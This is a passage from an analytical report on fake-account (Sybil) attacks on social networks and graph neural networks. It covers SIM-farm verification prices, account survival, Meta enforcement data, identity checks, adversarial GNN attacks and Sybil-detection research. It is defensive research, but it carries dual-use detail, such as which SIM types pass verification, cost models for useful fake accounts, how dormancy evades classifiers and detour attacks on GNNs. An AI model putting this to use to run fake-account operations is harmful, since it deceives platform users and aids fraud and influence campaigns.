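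A merchant who only wants likes or followers doesn't need any accounts, because commercial services sell individual actions from accounts they already control. In 2019 NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre in Riga, spent €300 on 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers, or about half a cent per action. The researchers traced the purchases to 18,739 accounts.

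States can use all of these routes, and they also hire help. Meta says influence operations now outsource work to freelancers and to contractors in other countries. The networks it catches tend to be small. Meta (2026) told a committee of the British Parliament that in the first half of 2026 it disrupted six covert influence networks from Iran, Russia, China and Pakistan. Together they had about 1,450 Facebook accounts and 704 Instagram accounts, or roughly 360 accounts per network. By contrast, one gift-card fraud network that Meta removed had more than 500,000 accounts and pages. A state that wants to persuade people may need fewer, more convincing accounts than a fraudster looking for victims, although the count leaves out any network that Meta missed.

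Only an insider fits the assumption, made in much of the research, that an attacker can change any link. An employee who can write to the database can add or delete links between strangers without using fake accounts.

### What phone verification costs

Most platforms check new users by texting a code to the phone number they give. Vendors who run racks of SIM cards, known as SIM farms, receive these codes and pass them on to buyers for a small fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, studies this market using a price index that the University of Cambridge maintains.

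The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* describes how researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. A script collects each vendor's price and stock for every combination of country and platform. The index uses four vendors at a time and keeps others in reserve. When it opened in July 2024, it covered 546 platforms and 198 regions.

The published price is an average weighted by stock. If one vendor offers 900,000 verifications at $0.10 and another offers 100,000 at $1.00, the index shows $0.19. The figure therefore mostly reflects the price of whatever vendors stock in bulk, which may include the virtual numbers that platforms find easiest to block. It is also an asking price, and doesn't show how many verifications customers bought.

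The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country | Average price across platforms | Platform | Average price across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
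| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

Prices are low partly because a vendor can use the same SIM card on hundreds of platforms. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, explains that vendors recover the cost of the card from verifications in high demand, such as those for Facebook and Telegram, and profit from the rest.

When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, their purchases worked 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. They attribute much of the gap to the type of SIM. Virtual numbers often carry data that identify them as belonging to a business provider, and many platforms now reject them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier is much harder to distinguish from a regular customer's.

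The success rate changes the real price. Let p be the price of one attempt and s the share of attempts that succeed. If the vendor charges for failures, a buyer needs 1/s attempts on average for each success, so a verified account costs

p / s.

At the US average of $0.26 per attempt, a successful registration costs $0.26 / 0.21 = $1.24 with the worse vendor and $0.26 / 0.90 = $0.29 with the better one. At Meta's global average of $0.08, it costs $0.38 and $0.09. These figures are rough because neither average is what the two vendors charged for US Facebook accounts, and the better vendor, which uses physical SIM cards, probably charged more. A buyer who pays for failures could pay that vendor up to about four times as much per attempt without spending more per success. If vendors refund failures, the success rate no longer affects the price, but some platforms ban the internet address behind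 a failed registration, and the buyer then needs another.

Even a successful verification buys only the right to open an account. The buyer also needs internet addresses and devices that don't give the operation away, a name and a picture, and the time of a person or a program to run the account. Then there are the accounts that the platform removes before they have done their work. If c stands for these other costs per account, and r for the share of accounts that survive until the attack needs them, each useful account costs

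(p/s + c) / r.

Suppose that phone codes cost $0.29 per account created (p/s) and other costs add $1 (c). A useful account then costs $2.58 if half of the accounts survive and $12.90 if a tenth do. Doubling the price of the phone code would add $0.58 in the first case and $2.90 in the second, so at costs like these the survival rate matters more to an attacker than the price of the code. How long an account must survive depends partly on how soon the service adds new accounts to its graph, which ranges from hours at Meta to probably days at VK.

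The price of codes alone wouldn't rule out even very large attacks. NIPA's smallest attack would need 1.94 million accounts on VK's graph, and the codes for them would have cost about $155,000 at the Russian average of $0.08 each. Keeping that many accounts alive and finding friends for them would be a much bigger task.

### How long fake accounts last

In *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, Schultz (2019), then the company's vice-president of analytics, described its defences. Facebook blocked some sign-ups before an account existed, for example by blocking ranges of internet addresses. Of the fake accounts it caught after sign-up, it removed most within minutes of their creation. Fakes that lasted longer often showed no early signs of malice, and Facebook left them up until they did.

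Meta counts the accounts it disables but not the sign-ups it blocks. The figures for 2025 come from two Meta reports under the European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, one covering the first half of the year and the other, *Report March 2026* (2026), covering the second.

| Quarter | Fake Facebook accounts that Meta acted on | Estimated share of users who were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
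| Q2 2025 | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

The last column doesn't show a steady rise, because Meta switched from counting monthly users to counting daily users halfway through the year. The number of removals is also a poor measure of danger. Schultz gives the example of a spammer who tries to create a million accounts from one IP address. Facebook removes them immediately, so they harm nobody, but they all count toward the total.

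The share of fakes among users is more informative than the count, and Schultz recommends using it instead. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company samples active users, and reviewers label each one fake or genuine. This finds fakes that the automatic systems missed, but a reviewer can mistake a convincing fake for a real person, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, because Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts a personal profile for a pet or a business as fake, even if it does no harm.

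The two columns together give a rough idea of how long fake accounts last. Suppose Facebook has 2 billion daily users and 5% of that number, or 100 million, are fake accounts. Removing 1.1 billion in a quarter means removing about 12 million a day, so if the number of fakes is stable, they last about eight days on average. But few accounts are likely to last close to the average. If 95% of the removed accounts disappear within minutes, the remaining 600,000 a day must last more than five months on average to keep the total at 100 million. Harmless pet profiles probably raise this average. Still, an attacker whose accounts survive the first hour may be able to keep many of them for a long time.

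Similarly, four in five of the likes, comments, views and followers that the NATO researchers bought were still online four weeks later. The test was done in 2019 and tracked the purchased activity rather than the accounts behind it, so it can't provide a survival rate for fake accounts today.

An account can also survive by staying dormant, since Meta explains that dormant accounts produce none of the behaviour its usual classifiers look for. Meta found the 575,000 accounts from Pakistan partly through signals at registration and partly through their names, which seemed to have been generated by a program that ignored how Hindi works. But an attacker who wants to influence a graph has to make links, and an account that makes them starts to produce the behaviour that the classifiers look for.

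Meta often cites another figure, its proactive rate, which was 99.9% for fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines it as

accounts disabled for being fake before any user reported them / all accounts disabled for being fake.

Neither number includes fake accounts that Meta never found. If a platform with a million fake accounts disables 1,000 of them, 999 before anyone complained, its proactive rate is 99.9% even though it has caught only 0.1% of the fakes. Meta points out that the rate doesn't reflect the violations it missed, and that a crude mass attack can raise the rate without any improvement in detection.

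The proactive rate also rises if users fail to recognise fakes, because they don't report them. In the gift-card fraud, people often took the posts for ordinary junk and may never have reported them. Donors to fake charities expect nothing in return, so many never learn of the fraud. A platform full of convincing fakes could therefore publish a very high rate.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had failed to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest the finding.

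Stricter removal would also remove genuine users. Schultz mentions teenagers who send many messages and older people who behave oddly because they are new to the internet. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that Meta's AI systems were deleting genuine accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. On a service with 2 billion genuine users, a rule that wrongly removed one in a thousand would shut out 2 million people. A platform therefore can't remove every new account that looks unusual, which leaves some opportunity for a patient attacker.

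### Identity checks and their limits

A platform can instead make accounts harder to get. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high price of verifications in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Verifications cost more in countries where SIM cards cost more, and Dek thinks this probably suppresses malicious activity.

A high price for accounts in one country has little effect if an attacker can use accounts from another. The researchers examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp tie accounts to visible phone numbers, so other users can see which country an account comes from, and an operation aimed at voters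 in one country needs local numbers. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about a US election without most readers noticing where it was registered. The researchers infer that influence operations drove the price rises, but their data cover only prices and stock, not who was buying.

Governments have begun to act against the suppliers. In October 2025, police in Latvia arrested seven people and seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards. iTnews' *Euro cops take down cybercrime network with 49 million fake accounts* reports that customers had used the service to create almost 50 million accounts. That is more than 1,200 accounts per seized card, though the operators had probably used many other cards before the raid. The service supplied numbers to people in more than 80 countries, according to CyberScoop.

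Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, bans possessing or supplying SIM farms without a legitimate reason. The UK government had said the ban would take effect six months after the law passed, and that offenders in England and Wales would face an unlimited fine. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. But vendors inside Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. A national ban can therefore make local accounts scarce without protecting the country's users from accounts registered with foreign numbers.

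Some platforms try to check for a person rather than a phone. Reddit, for example, announced human checks in March 2026. Such a check can stop a program that runs unattended, but one worker can pass it for many accounts unless the platform also compares each person with everyone who has already passed.

Proof-of-personhood schemes aim to close this gap by giving each person only one credential. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, does this by scanning people's irises. The scheme's operator serves as Douceur's trusted authority. The scheme limits Sybil accounts only if each platform accepts each credential just once. An attacker who wants 1,000 accounts then needs the credentials of 1,000 people, and has to pay, deceive or rob each of them. The scan doesn't show whether the person who passed it is the one who now runs the account. Asking for the proof again at intervals, as in Douceur's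 repeated tests, could partly remedy this. An owner who has sold an account would then have to remain available, and the attacker would have to keep paying them instead of paying once.

Some graphs are closed to outsiders. A bank's graph of its customers contains people whose identity the bank has checked, and a company's graph of staff logins contains only accounts its administrators have created. An outsider has to take over an existing account, use a stolen identity or recruit someone inside. The owner of such a graph can therefore learn little about outsiders from experiments that inject nodes freely. Experiments in which the attacker controls a few existing nodes are a better match. Outsiders may still be able to create some links, for instance by sending money to a bank's customers from accounts elsewhere.

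### What AI agents change

AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could run a fake account day after day, writing posts, answering messages and adapting to each contact. In August 2026 Meta said it hadn't yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale. Scammers already used AI to produce profiles, images and messages in bulk, but they still had trouble automating their dealings with the financial system. They also found it hard to expand their online operations, because established platforms have long experience in detecting automation.

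Agents make it cheaper to run an account, but not necessarily to pass an identity check. An account's total cost is a + bt, where a is the cost of getting it, b is the monthly cost of running it, and t is the number of months. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose someone paid $5 an hour spends an hour a month on each account for six months. If getting the account takes only a $0.29 phone code, the total is $30.29. An agent that does the same work for $0.50 a month cuts this to $3.29, about a ninth. If getting the account costs $50 because a real person must lend their identity, the agent cuts the total only from $80 to $53. Agents therefore help an attacker most on platforms with weak identity checks.

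Some identity checks may become easier to pass as image and video generators improve. A platform that asks for a photo of an ID card or a short video of a face has to tell real images from generated ones. AI helps attackers less with checks that require a physical SIM card or a person to show up at a scanner.

Agents could also make it easier to keep an otherwise dormant account active. The account could post and chat at an ordinary pace from its first day, rather than lying idle and then suddenly sending hundreds of friend requests. This would keep it in graphs that leave out inactive users. It would still need a device and an internet connection. The gift-card network's accounts claimed to be in many countries, but a small number of devices ran a disproportionate share of them, which was one of the signs Meta used to recognise the operation.

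## What links and profile data a new account can obtain

A newly registered account has no links, so it does not affect how a graph neural network (GNN) represents other accounts. It needs links to gain influence, but can make only some of them without another person's agreement.

### Links that need someone else's decision

The injection attacks described earlier put the links between existing and new nodes in a block B and repeat them in the opposite corner of the matrix as Bᵀ. This suits friendships, which always run both ways. A follow runs one way, so on a follow network the two corners need separate blocks:

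A′ = [ A  B ; F  C ].

A 1 in row i and column j now means that account i follows account j. F contains the follows from the attacker's accounts to genuine users, B the follows from genuine users to the attacker's accounts, and C the follows among the attacker's accounts. Someone who only registers accounts can fill in F and C freely. Each entry in B depends on a genuine user, and A is out of reach. Other graphs divide up in a similar way:

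| Graph | Between existing nodes | From the attacker's accounts to existing nodes | From genuine users to the attacker's nodes | Among the attacker's nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow network | Closed | Open, except for private accounts | Each user decides | Open |
| Friendship network | Closed | Each user decides | The same links as in the previous column | Open |
| User-item graph | Closed | Open, though a purchase costs money | Each user decides whether to click or buy | Open |
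| Review graph | Closed | Open if the site publishes the review | Each user decides whether to write a review | Open if the site publishes the review |

Suppose a follow network has 1,000 genuine accounts and an attacker adds 10. There are then 1,010 × 1,009 = 1,019,090 possible follows. An experiment that lets the attacker edit any link lets them change all of these, but the attacker's own accounts can create only 10 × 1,009 = 10,090, or about 1%. On a friendship network, the attacker can freely create the 45 possible friendships among the 10 accounts, but a genuine user must accept each of the 10,000 possible friendships between those accounts and the genuine ones.

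Many models turn every follow into a two-way link, so a fake account that follows a target becomes the target's neighbour, just as if the target had followed it back. The attacker then no longer needs B.

### An attack that respects link direction

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Trust in Directed Graphs*, which they revised in 2026, designed an attack that treats in-links and out-links differently. They argue that it is easy to flood a user with followers, whereas changing whom the user follows requires breaking into the user's account. Their Restricted Directed Graph Attack (RDGA) lets the attacker add or remove any link except the out-links of the targets:

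A′ = A + (1 − 2A) ⊙ P ⊙ M.

Here 1 is a matrix of ones, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The entries of 1 − 2A are +1 where there is no link and −1 where a link exists, so adding them creates missing links or deletes existing ones. P has a 1 for every change the attacker wants to make. M is the mask, with zeros in the targets' rows and ones everywhere else.

To find a good P, the attack first adjusts its entries along the gradient, allowing any value between 0 and 1 and skipping the masked rows. It then uses these values as probabilities to draw several versions of P made up of only zeros and ones, and keeps the most damaging one within the budget. At the full budget, the attacker can make as many changes as the target has links.

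The main tests used citation networks, where an out-link is a reference that a paper makes. Hou and colleagues attacked 20 papers in each of 10 random splits of the data, so each percentage is based on 200 targets. On Cora-ML, a graph convolutional network classified 89.5% of the targets correctly without an attack, 66.0% at a quarter of the full attack budget and 12.0% at the full budget. A neural network that ignored links classified 73.5% correctly, regardless of how the attacker changed them.

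An obvious defence is to have the model average only over the nodes that a target links to. This reduced accuracy only slightly, to 86.5% without an attack. It also seemed to stop the attack. When the attacker planned the changes on an ordinary graph convolutional network and transferred them to the new model, accuracy stayed at 86.5% even at the full budget. However, 96% of the planned changes were to links pointing at the targets, which the new model did not use.

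But the defence failed against an adaptive attack, which the attacker plans against the defended model. Accuracy fell to 52.0% at a quarter of the budget and 10.5% at the full budget. Since the attacker couldn't change which nodes a target linked to, it changed which nodes the target's neighbours linked to. If target t links to z, and the attacker makes z link to a misleading node x, then x's data reach z in the model's first round and t in its second. At half the full budget, 66% of the attacker's changes used this indirect route.

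### Giving out-links more weight

Hou and colleagues' remedy is to use both directions but trust out-links more. They replace A with

A_β = βA + (1 − β)Aᵀ

and scale each row to add up to 1. With β = 0.5 the model treats both directions alike, and with β = 1 it ignores in-links.

To choose β, they compare a direct attack, in which the attacker's node links to the target, with the detour through a neighbour. The influence of the direct attack is proportional to 1 − β because it uses one in-link. The influence of the detour is proportional to β² because it uses two out-links. If all the nodes involved have the same total link weight, the two influences are 2(1 − β) and β² on a common scale:

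| β | Direct attack | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The worse of the two is smallest when they are equal, at β = √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The best value shifts in real graphs because nodes differ in their number of links. Among 10,000 samples from Cora-ML, the median best value was 0.79.

The next table shows the percentage of targets that each model classified correctly. SoftMedian is an existing defence that gives less weight to neighbours whose data lie far from the median.

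| Model | Cora-ML, no attack | Cora-ML, full budget, transferred | Cora-ML, full budget, adaptive | Citeseer, full budget, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores links | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 49.0 |
| Graph convolutional network | 89.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| The same, with weighted directions | 90.0 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 20.5 |
| SoftMedian | 91.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 26.0 |
| The same, with weighted directions | 92.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 48.0 |

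On Cora-ML the remedy works well, especially when combined with SoftMedian. On Citeseer it helps both models, but under a full attack even the stronger one performs no better than a model that ignores links. So the remedy is much better than treating links as two-way, but it doesn't guarantee that using the graph is worthwhile.

All these figures concern an attacker much stronger than someone who opens accounts. The mask protects only the targets' out-links, so the attacker may still rewrite the out-links of every other genuine node, and the detour depends on doing so. On a follow network, this would mean controlling the accounts that the target follows, and in a citation network, inserting references into papers that other people have already published.

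A mask for someone who only opens accounts would have zeros in the rows of all genuine nodes. Under that mask, the model that uses only out-links is safe from evasion as long as no genuine user follows a fake account. Every path of out-links from a target then stays among genuine accounts, so the fake accounts' data never reach the target. The model that fell to 10.5% would keep its 86.5% against any number of new accounts. This protection wouldn't extend to poisoning, because fake accounts in the training data could still change the model's weights.

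Some users follow strangers back. If a target follows 200 accounts and each has a 1% chance of following a given fake account, the chance that at least one does is 87%. But if the account that followed back also follows 200 others, the fake account's data would make up less than 1 part in 40,000 of the target's average after two rounds. The detour is so effective on Cora-ML partly because a typical paper there has only a handful of links.

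Hou and colleagues also tried G-NIA, the attack that adds a single node, and found that weighting the directions greatly reduced its effect. This test is the closest to what a new account can do.

### Detecting Sybils by their scarce friendships

Several Sybil defences rely on friendship networks having few attack edges, which are links between Sybil accounts and genuine users. If so, the genuine users form one well-connected region and the Sybil accounts form another, with only those few links between them.

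SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008) use random walks to detect Sybil accounts. A user who wants to check a stranger starts walks from both accounts and accepts the stranger if the walks meet. According to *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), SybilGuard looks for walks that meet at a node, and SybilLimit for walks that meet at a link. Walks from genuine users usually stay in the genuine region and meet there, but walks from a Sybil account can reach that region only across an attack edge, which is a link between a Sybil account and a genuine one.

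SybilGuard and SybilLimit cap the number of Sybil accounts that get in but don't guarantee keeping them all out. *Preserving Link Privacy in Social Network Based Systems* (2012) points out that this number grows in proportion to both the number of attack edges and the length of SybilLimit's walks. In a network of n users, SybilGuard's limit per attack edge grows roughly with the square root of n, while SybilLimit's grows only with log n. For a million users, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14. Both limits also include a constant factor, so these numbers show only how much SybilLimit improved on SybilGuard.

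The limits assume that the genuine region is fast-mixing, meaning that a short random walk can end up almost anywhere in it, but real networks contain communities with few links between them. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) reports that an experimental comparison found that SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar systems all in effect rank accounts by how well connected they are to a trusted account. Genuine users in a community poorly connected to the trusted account can therefore look like Sybil accounts.

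SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, developed for a whole network rather than for individual users, starts from accounts that staff have checked. It spreads these accounts over many communities and divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In each round, every account passes its trust on to its friends in equal parts, so the trust of account v after round i is

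Tᵢ(v) = sum over all friends u of v of Tᵢ₋₁(u) / d(u),

where d(u) is u's number of friends. If this continued indefinitely, each account's trust would depend only on its number of friends. SybilRank stops after about log n rounds, before much trust has crossed the attack edges. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

In an example with five genuine and four Sybil accounts, Cao and colleagues start with 648 units of trust on two genuine accounts. After four rounds, the genuine accounts hold 550 units and the Sybils hold 98. They also prove that if an attacker places g attack edges at random in a fast-mixing network, the number of Sybils that rank above genuine users grows no faster than g log n.

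SybilRank was tested at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with 11 million users. Fourteen employees reviewed accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Almost all of the 50,000 accounts SybilRank ranked most suspicious were fake, as were about 90% of the top 200,000. This is strong evidence that many fake accounts had few friends among genuine users. The test doesn't measure how many fake accounts with many such friends SybilRank missed.

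Simulations by Cao and colleagues suggest that SybilRank works well only when attack edges are very scarce. They attached 5,000 Sybil accounts to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users. With 1,500 attack edges, or 0.3 per Sybil, a random genuine user ranked above a random Sybil only 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### How many friends fake accounts get

Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011), in *The Socialbot Network*, measured how readily real people befriend fake accounts. They used a program to run 102 Facebook accounts for eight weeks. The accounts first sent friend requests to 5,053 users chosen at random, and 19.3% accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 54.6% accepted. Among users with many mutual friends, the rate reached 80%. The accounts also received 331 friend requests.

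*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) compared 1,000 Sybil accounts with 1,000 genuine ones on Renren, then the largest social network in China.

| Network | Who sent the requests | Requests accepted | Average number of requests per new friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Researchers' accounts, to random users | 19.3% | 5.2 |
| Facebook | Researchers' accounts, to friends of friends | 54.6% | 1.8 |
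| Renren | Sybil accounts | 26% | 3.8 |
| Renren | Genuine users | 79% | 1.3 |

The earlier example, in which a target accepts one in five strangers and an attacker needs 15 accounts to gain three fake neighbours, is close to what happened on Facebook. At the rate for friends of friends, five or six accounts would be enough on average. These figures assume that every user accepts requests at the average rate and decides on each one independently. But some users refuse all strangers, however many accounts send requests. That stops an attacker who needs to reach one of those users in particular, though an attacker who only wants many friends can try someone else.

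By the end of the Facebook experiment, the 102 accounts had 3,055 friends, or about 30 each. This is a hundred times the rate at which SybilRank's ranking had already become poor in simulation. SybilLimit's guarantee is also useless at this rate. The natural logarithm of Facebook's 750 million users is about 20, so with a constant factor of 1, the guarantee would allow about 62,000 Sybil accounts for 3,055 attack edges, roughly 600 times as many as the researchers had. Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that defences shouldn't assume Sybil accounts have few genuine friends.

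Attack edges were even more plentiful on Renren. Yang and colleagues examined about 660,000 Sybil accounts that Renren had banned and found that 80% had no Sybil friends. The largest connected group of Sybils had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among them and 9.8 million attack edges, or 155 per account. In every connected group, attack edges outnumbered the links between Sybils.

Most links between Sybils seemed to be accidental. They appeared at random points in an account's life, whereas an attacker building a cluster would probably have created them first. The attackers' software looked for popular users, who are more likely to accept requests from strangers. Some of these popular users were Sybils, which accept nearly every request.

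Cao and colleagues knew of both studies and replied that SybilRank doesn't need Sybil accounts to form a tight group, only to have few links to genuine users. They designed it for cheap accounts created in bulk, and they cited another study in which fake accounts had mostly befriended other fakes. Their reply answers the finding that most Sybils on Renren had no Sybil friends, but not the finding of 155 attack edges per account.

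The disagreement probably comes partly from how the accounts were sampled. Renren had caught most of the accounts in its sample with earlier methods, and the rest came from a detector that looked for accounts sending many friend requests. Such accounts would tend to have many attack edges, whereas SybilRank could find only accounts with few attack edges at Tuenti. Both kinds of account evidently existed, so a defence that assumes attack edges are scarce can remove many of the fake accounts that attackers create in bulk with little effort, but not the ones they have worked to connect.

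Íntegro, a later system, predicts which genuine users are likely to accept friend requests from fake accounts. It gives these users' links less weight, so less trust crosses the attack edges. Boshmaf (2016) reported that at Tuenti, Íntegro detected fake accounts with up to ten times the precision of SybilRank.

### What an account's friend requests reveal

Fake accounts that get enough friends may still be recognisable by how they behave while getting them. On Renren, one sign was that few of a fake account's friends were friends with each other. Yang and colleagues measured this with the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a user's friends who are also friends. A user's first 50 friends form 1,225 pairs. On average, about 47 of these pairs were friends if the user was genuine, and fewer than one if the account was fake.

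The detector combined this measure with the number of requests an account sent and the share that other users accepted. In tests, it correctly classified about 99% of both Sybil and genuine accounts, and Renren used a version of it to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months. Renren already knew which test accounts were Sybils, so accuracy may have been lower on Sybils that its earlier methods had missed.

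Accepted friend requests were a weaker signal on Facebook. In *Friend or Faux*, Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020) found that other users rarely or never rejected the requests of many fake accounts. Among new accounts, the share of rejected requests had a less than 0.7 chance of ranking a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5.

Their own method, SybilEdge, considers who received each request and how that person usually treats fake accounts. It starts with the overall odds that a new account is fake and multiplies them by two ratios for each person j whom the account asks:

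- the share of fake accounts' requests that go to j, divided by the share of genuine users' requests that go to j
- the chance that j would give the observed answer to a fake account, divided by the chance that j would give it to a genuine user.

For example, suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, so the odds that a new account is fake are 1 to 19. The account sends a request to someone who accepts 80% of requests from genuine accounts and 10% from fake ones, and whom both kinds of account are equally likely to ask. If this person refuses, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the probability that the account is fake becomes 19%. A second refusal from a similar person raises it to 52%. If the first person had accepted instead, the probability would have fallen to 0.7%. An acceptance from someone who accepts every request would have left it at 5%.

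The method works because users differ in which kind of account they tend to accept and which kind tends to send them requests. More than a third of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept one kind of account, fake or genuine, as the other. For 65% of users, one kind was at least 1.5 times as likely as the other to send them a request.

Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of friend requests and tested it on accounts from the following week. It scored 0.91 for accounts that had sent more than 15 requests. In a separate test in a country with about a million users, the best older graph method scored at most 0.77, and did no better than guessing for accounts that had sent more than 45 requests. The older methods failed mainly because some fake accounts had befriended many people who accept any request, which made the fake accounts look well connected.

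Facebook's other classifiers supplied the labels for the test, so any fake account they missed counted as genuine. However, some accounts that appeared to be misclassified belonged to real people who had sent many unwanted requests.

An attacker could respond by sending requests to people whom fake accounts seldom ask. SybilEdge can counter this by ignoring who receives the requests, but its score then drops from 0.91 to 0.80. Recipients' answers are harder to fake, because to look genuine an account needs to be accepted by people who usually refuse fakes, and each failed request counts against it.

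These results suggest that attack edges differ greatly in difficulty and risk, although the usual budgets count them all equally. An edge to someone who accepts every request is easy to get and hardly affects detection. Careful users are much harder to connect to, and each attempt exposes the account.

### What an account holder can put in a profile

A new account's data also come from several sources, and its holder controls only some of them.

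| Data | Where they come from |
|---|---|
| Name, description, pictures, posts | The holder writes or uploads them |
| Age, gender, location | The holder states them, though some services check |
| Number of accounts followed | The holder chooses |
| Time since registration | The holder waits, or buys an older account |
| Record of past activity | The holder builds it up over time, or gets it with an older account |
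| Followers, friends, share of friend requests accepted | Other users decide |

*Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, a survey by Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), argues that a fake account can easily manipulate its profile and posts but has "little to no control" over its position in the graph, because other users decide whether to accept it. The survey adds that detectors that examine each account in isolation are now less reliable because AI tools produce realistic pictures, descriptions and posts. The survey is right about profile data, but the Facebook and Renren studies show that attackers can also have considerable control over links.

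Profile data can also help an account get links. On Renren, 77.3% of the Sybil profiles were female, compared with 46.5% of users. In the Facebook experiment, random users accepted 22.3% of requests from female profiles and 15.9% from male ones. An attacker may therefore have to choose between the profile that best misleads a model and the one that people are most likely to befriend.

Some profile data depend on the links. In the matrix for follow networks, the number of followers of account j is the sum of column j. If an experiment lets the attacker choose all of a new node's data, the result may be an account with a listed count of 50,000 followers but no in-links. A real attacker with 1,000 accounts could have them follow one another, which would give each 999 followers. To get more, the attacker would need more accounts or genuine followers. Injection attacks on citation networks do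 not have this problem because the data are the words of a paper, which its author can choose freely.

The holder gets more control if users' own devices encode the data. In some privacy schemes, each device adds random noise to a user's data before sending them, and the company averages the noise out over many neighbours. He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Devil's Hand*, attack such a scheme with fake users who send the most extreme values it permits. The noise makes these values larger than any true value could be. In one of the mechanisms they test, true values lie between −1 and 1, but the noisy ones can be as large as

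(e^(ε/2) + 1) / (e^(ε/2) − 1),

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For ε = 1 the maximum is about 4.1. In the toy detector from the first section, an attacker limited to values of −1 needed 101 new accounts to flip the verdict on a target with d = 100. With values of −4.1, 25 would be enough on average. Stronger privacy would reduce the number further.

He and colleagues allow each target only one link to a fake user and give the attacker no information about the targets. They recognise that the attacker can't control genuine users and must send them friend requests. But their attack links a fake user to every target, as if all the targets had accepted the requests.

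On some platforms, the account holder chooses a text or a picture and the company's software turns it into numbers. If the numbers only record which words occur, an attacker can produce almost any pattern by choosing words. If a language model produces the numbers, this is harder, because the attacker has to find a text that the model turns into the desired pattern, and for many patterns no readable text may exist.

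In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested 24 models that combine a language model with a GNN against six attacks on links and three on text. The text attacks changed characters, words or whole sentences. The models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than a baseline with a simpler encoding of the text, especially when the attacker made many changes. This also held on papers published after many of the language models were released, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from answers in the training data. Attacking both links and text did more damage than attacking either alone. As a defence, Ma and colleagues used the language models' representations to clean up the graph, which sometimes raised accuracy above its level before the attack.

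These results are encouraging for services that use language models to read profiles, such as LinkedIn, but the attacker in the tests can edit the links and texts of existing nodes. On a social network, that would mean rewriting other people's profiles. Someone with a new account can write only their own profile, and in a GNN that text affects other users only through the links the account has obtained.

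## What attackers know, and whether to assume the worst case

Besides accounts and links, an attacker needs to know whom to connect to, what to write in a profile, and whether an earlier attempt worked. Most of the attacks described so far rely on a complete copy of the graph, and some also use the training labels or the model's scores. An outsider can get very little of this information from a real platform.

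### What an outsider can see

| Information | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|
| Public profiles, posts and follows | Yes, up to the platform's limits on copying |
| Friend lists | Only if the users leave them visible |
| Recommendations shown to the attacker's own accounts | Yes |
| Whether the attacker's own accounts survive | Yes, but often late and without a reason |
| How the company builds its graph and what type of model it uses | Often, from the company's research papers |
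| Other users' clicks and private links | No |
| Training labels, fraud scores and model weights | No, unless someone publishes or leaks them |

An attacker who copied every public page would still not have the whole graph, because Twitter's and Meta's systems learn partly from clicks, which other users can't see. A system's design is easier to find out, since Pinterest, LinkedIn and Meta have all published descriptions of theirs.

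Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, call a system invisible if its ordinary users may not know whether it acted, when or why. Their example is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, including how an account interacts with the social graph.
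4. The application layer classifies the content itself.

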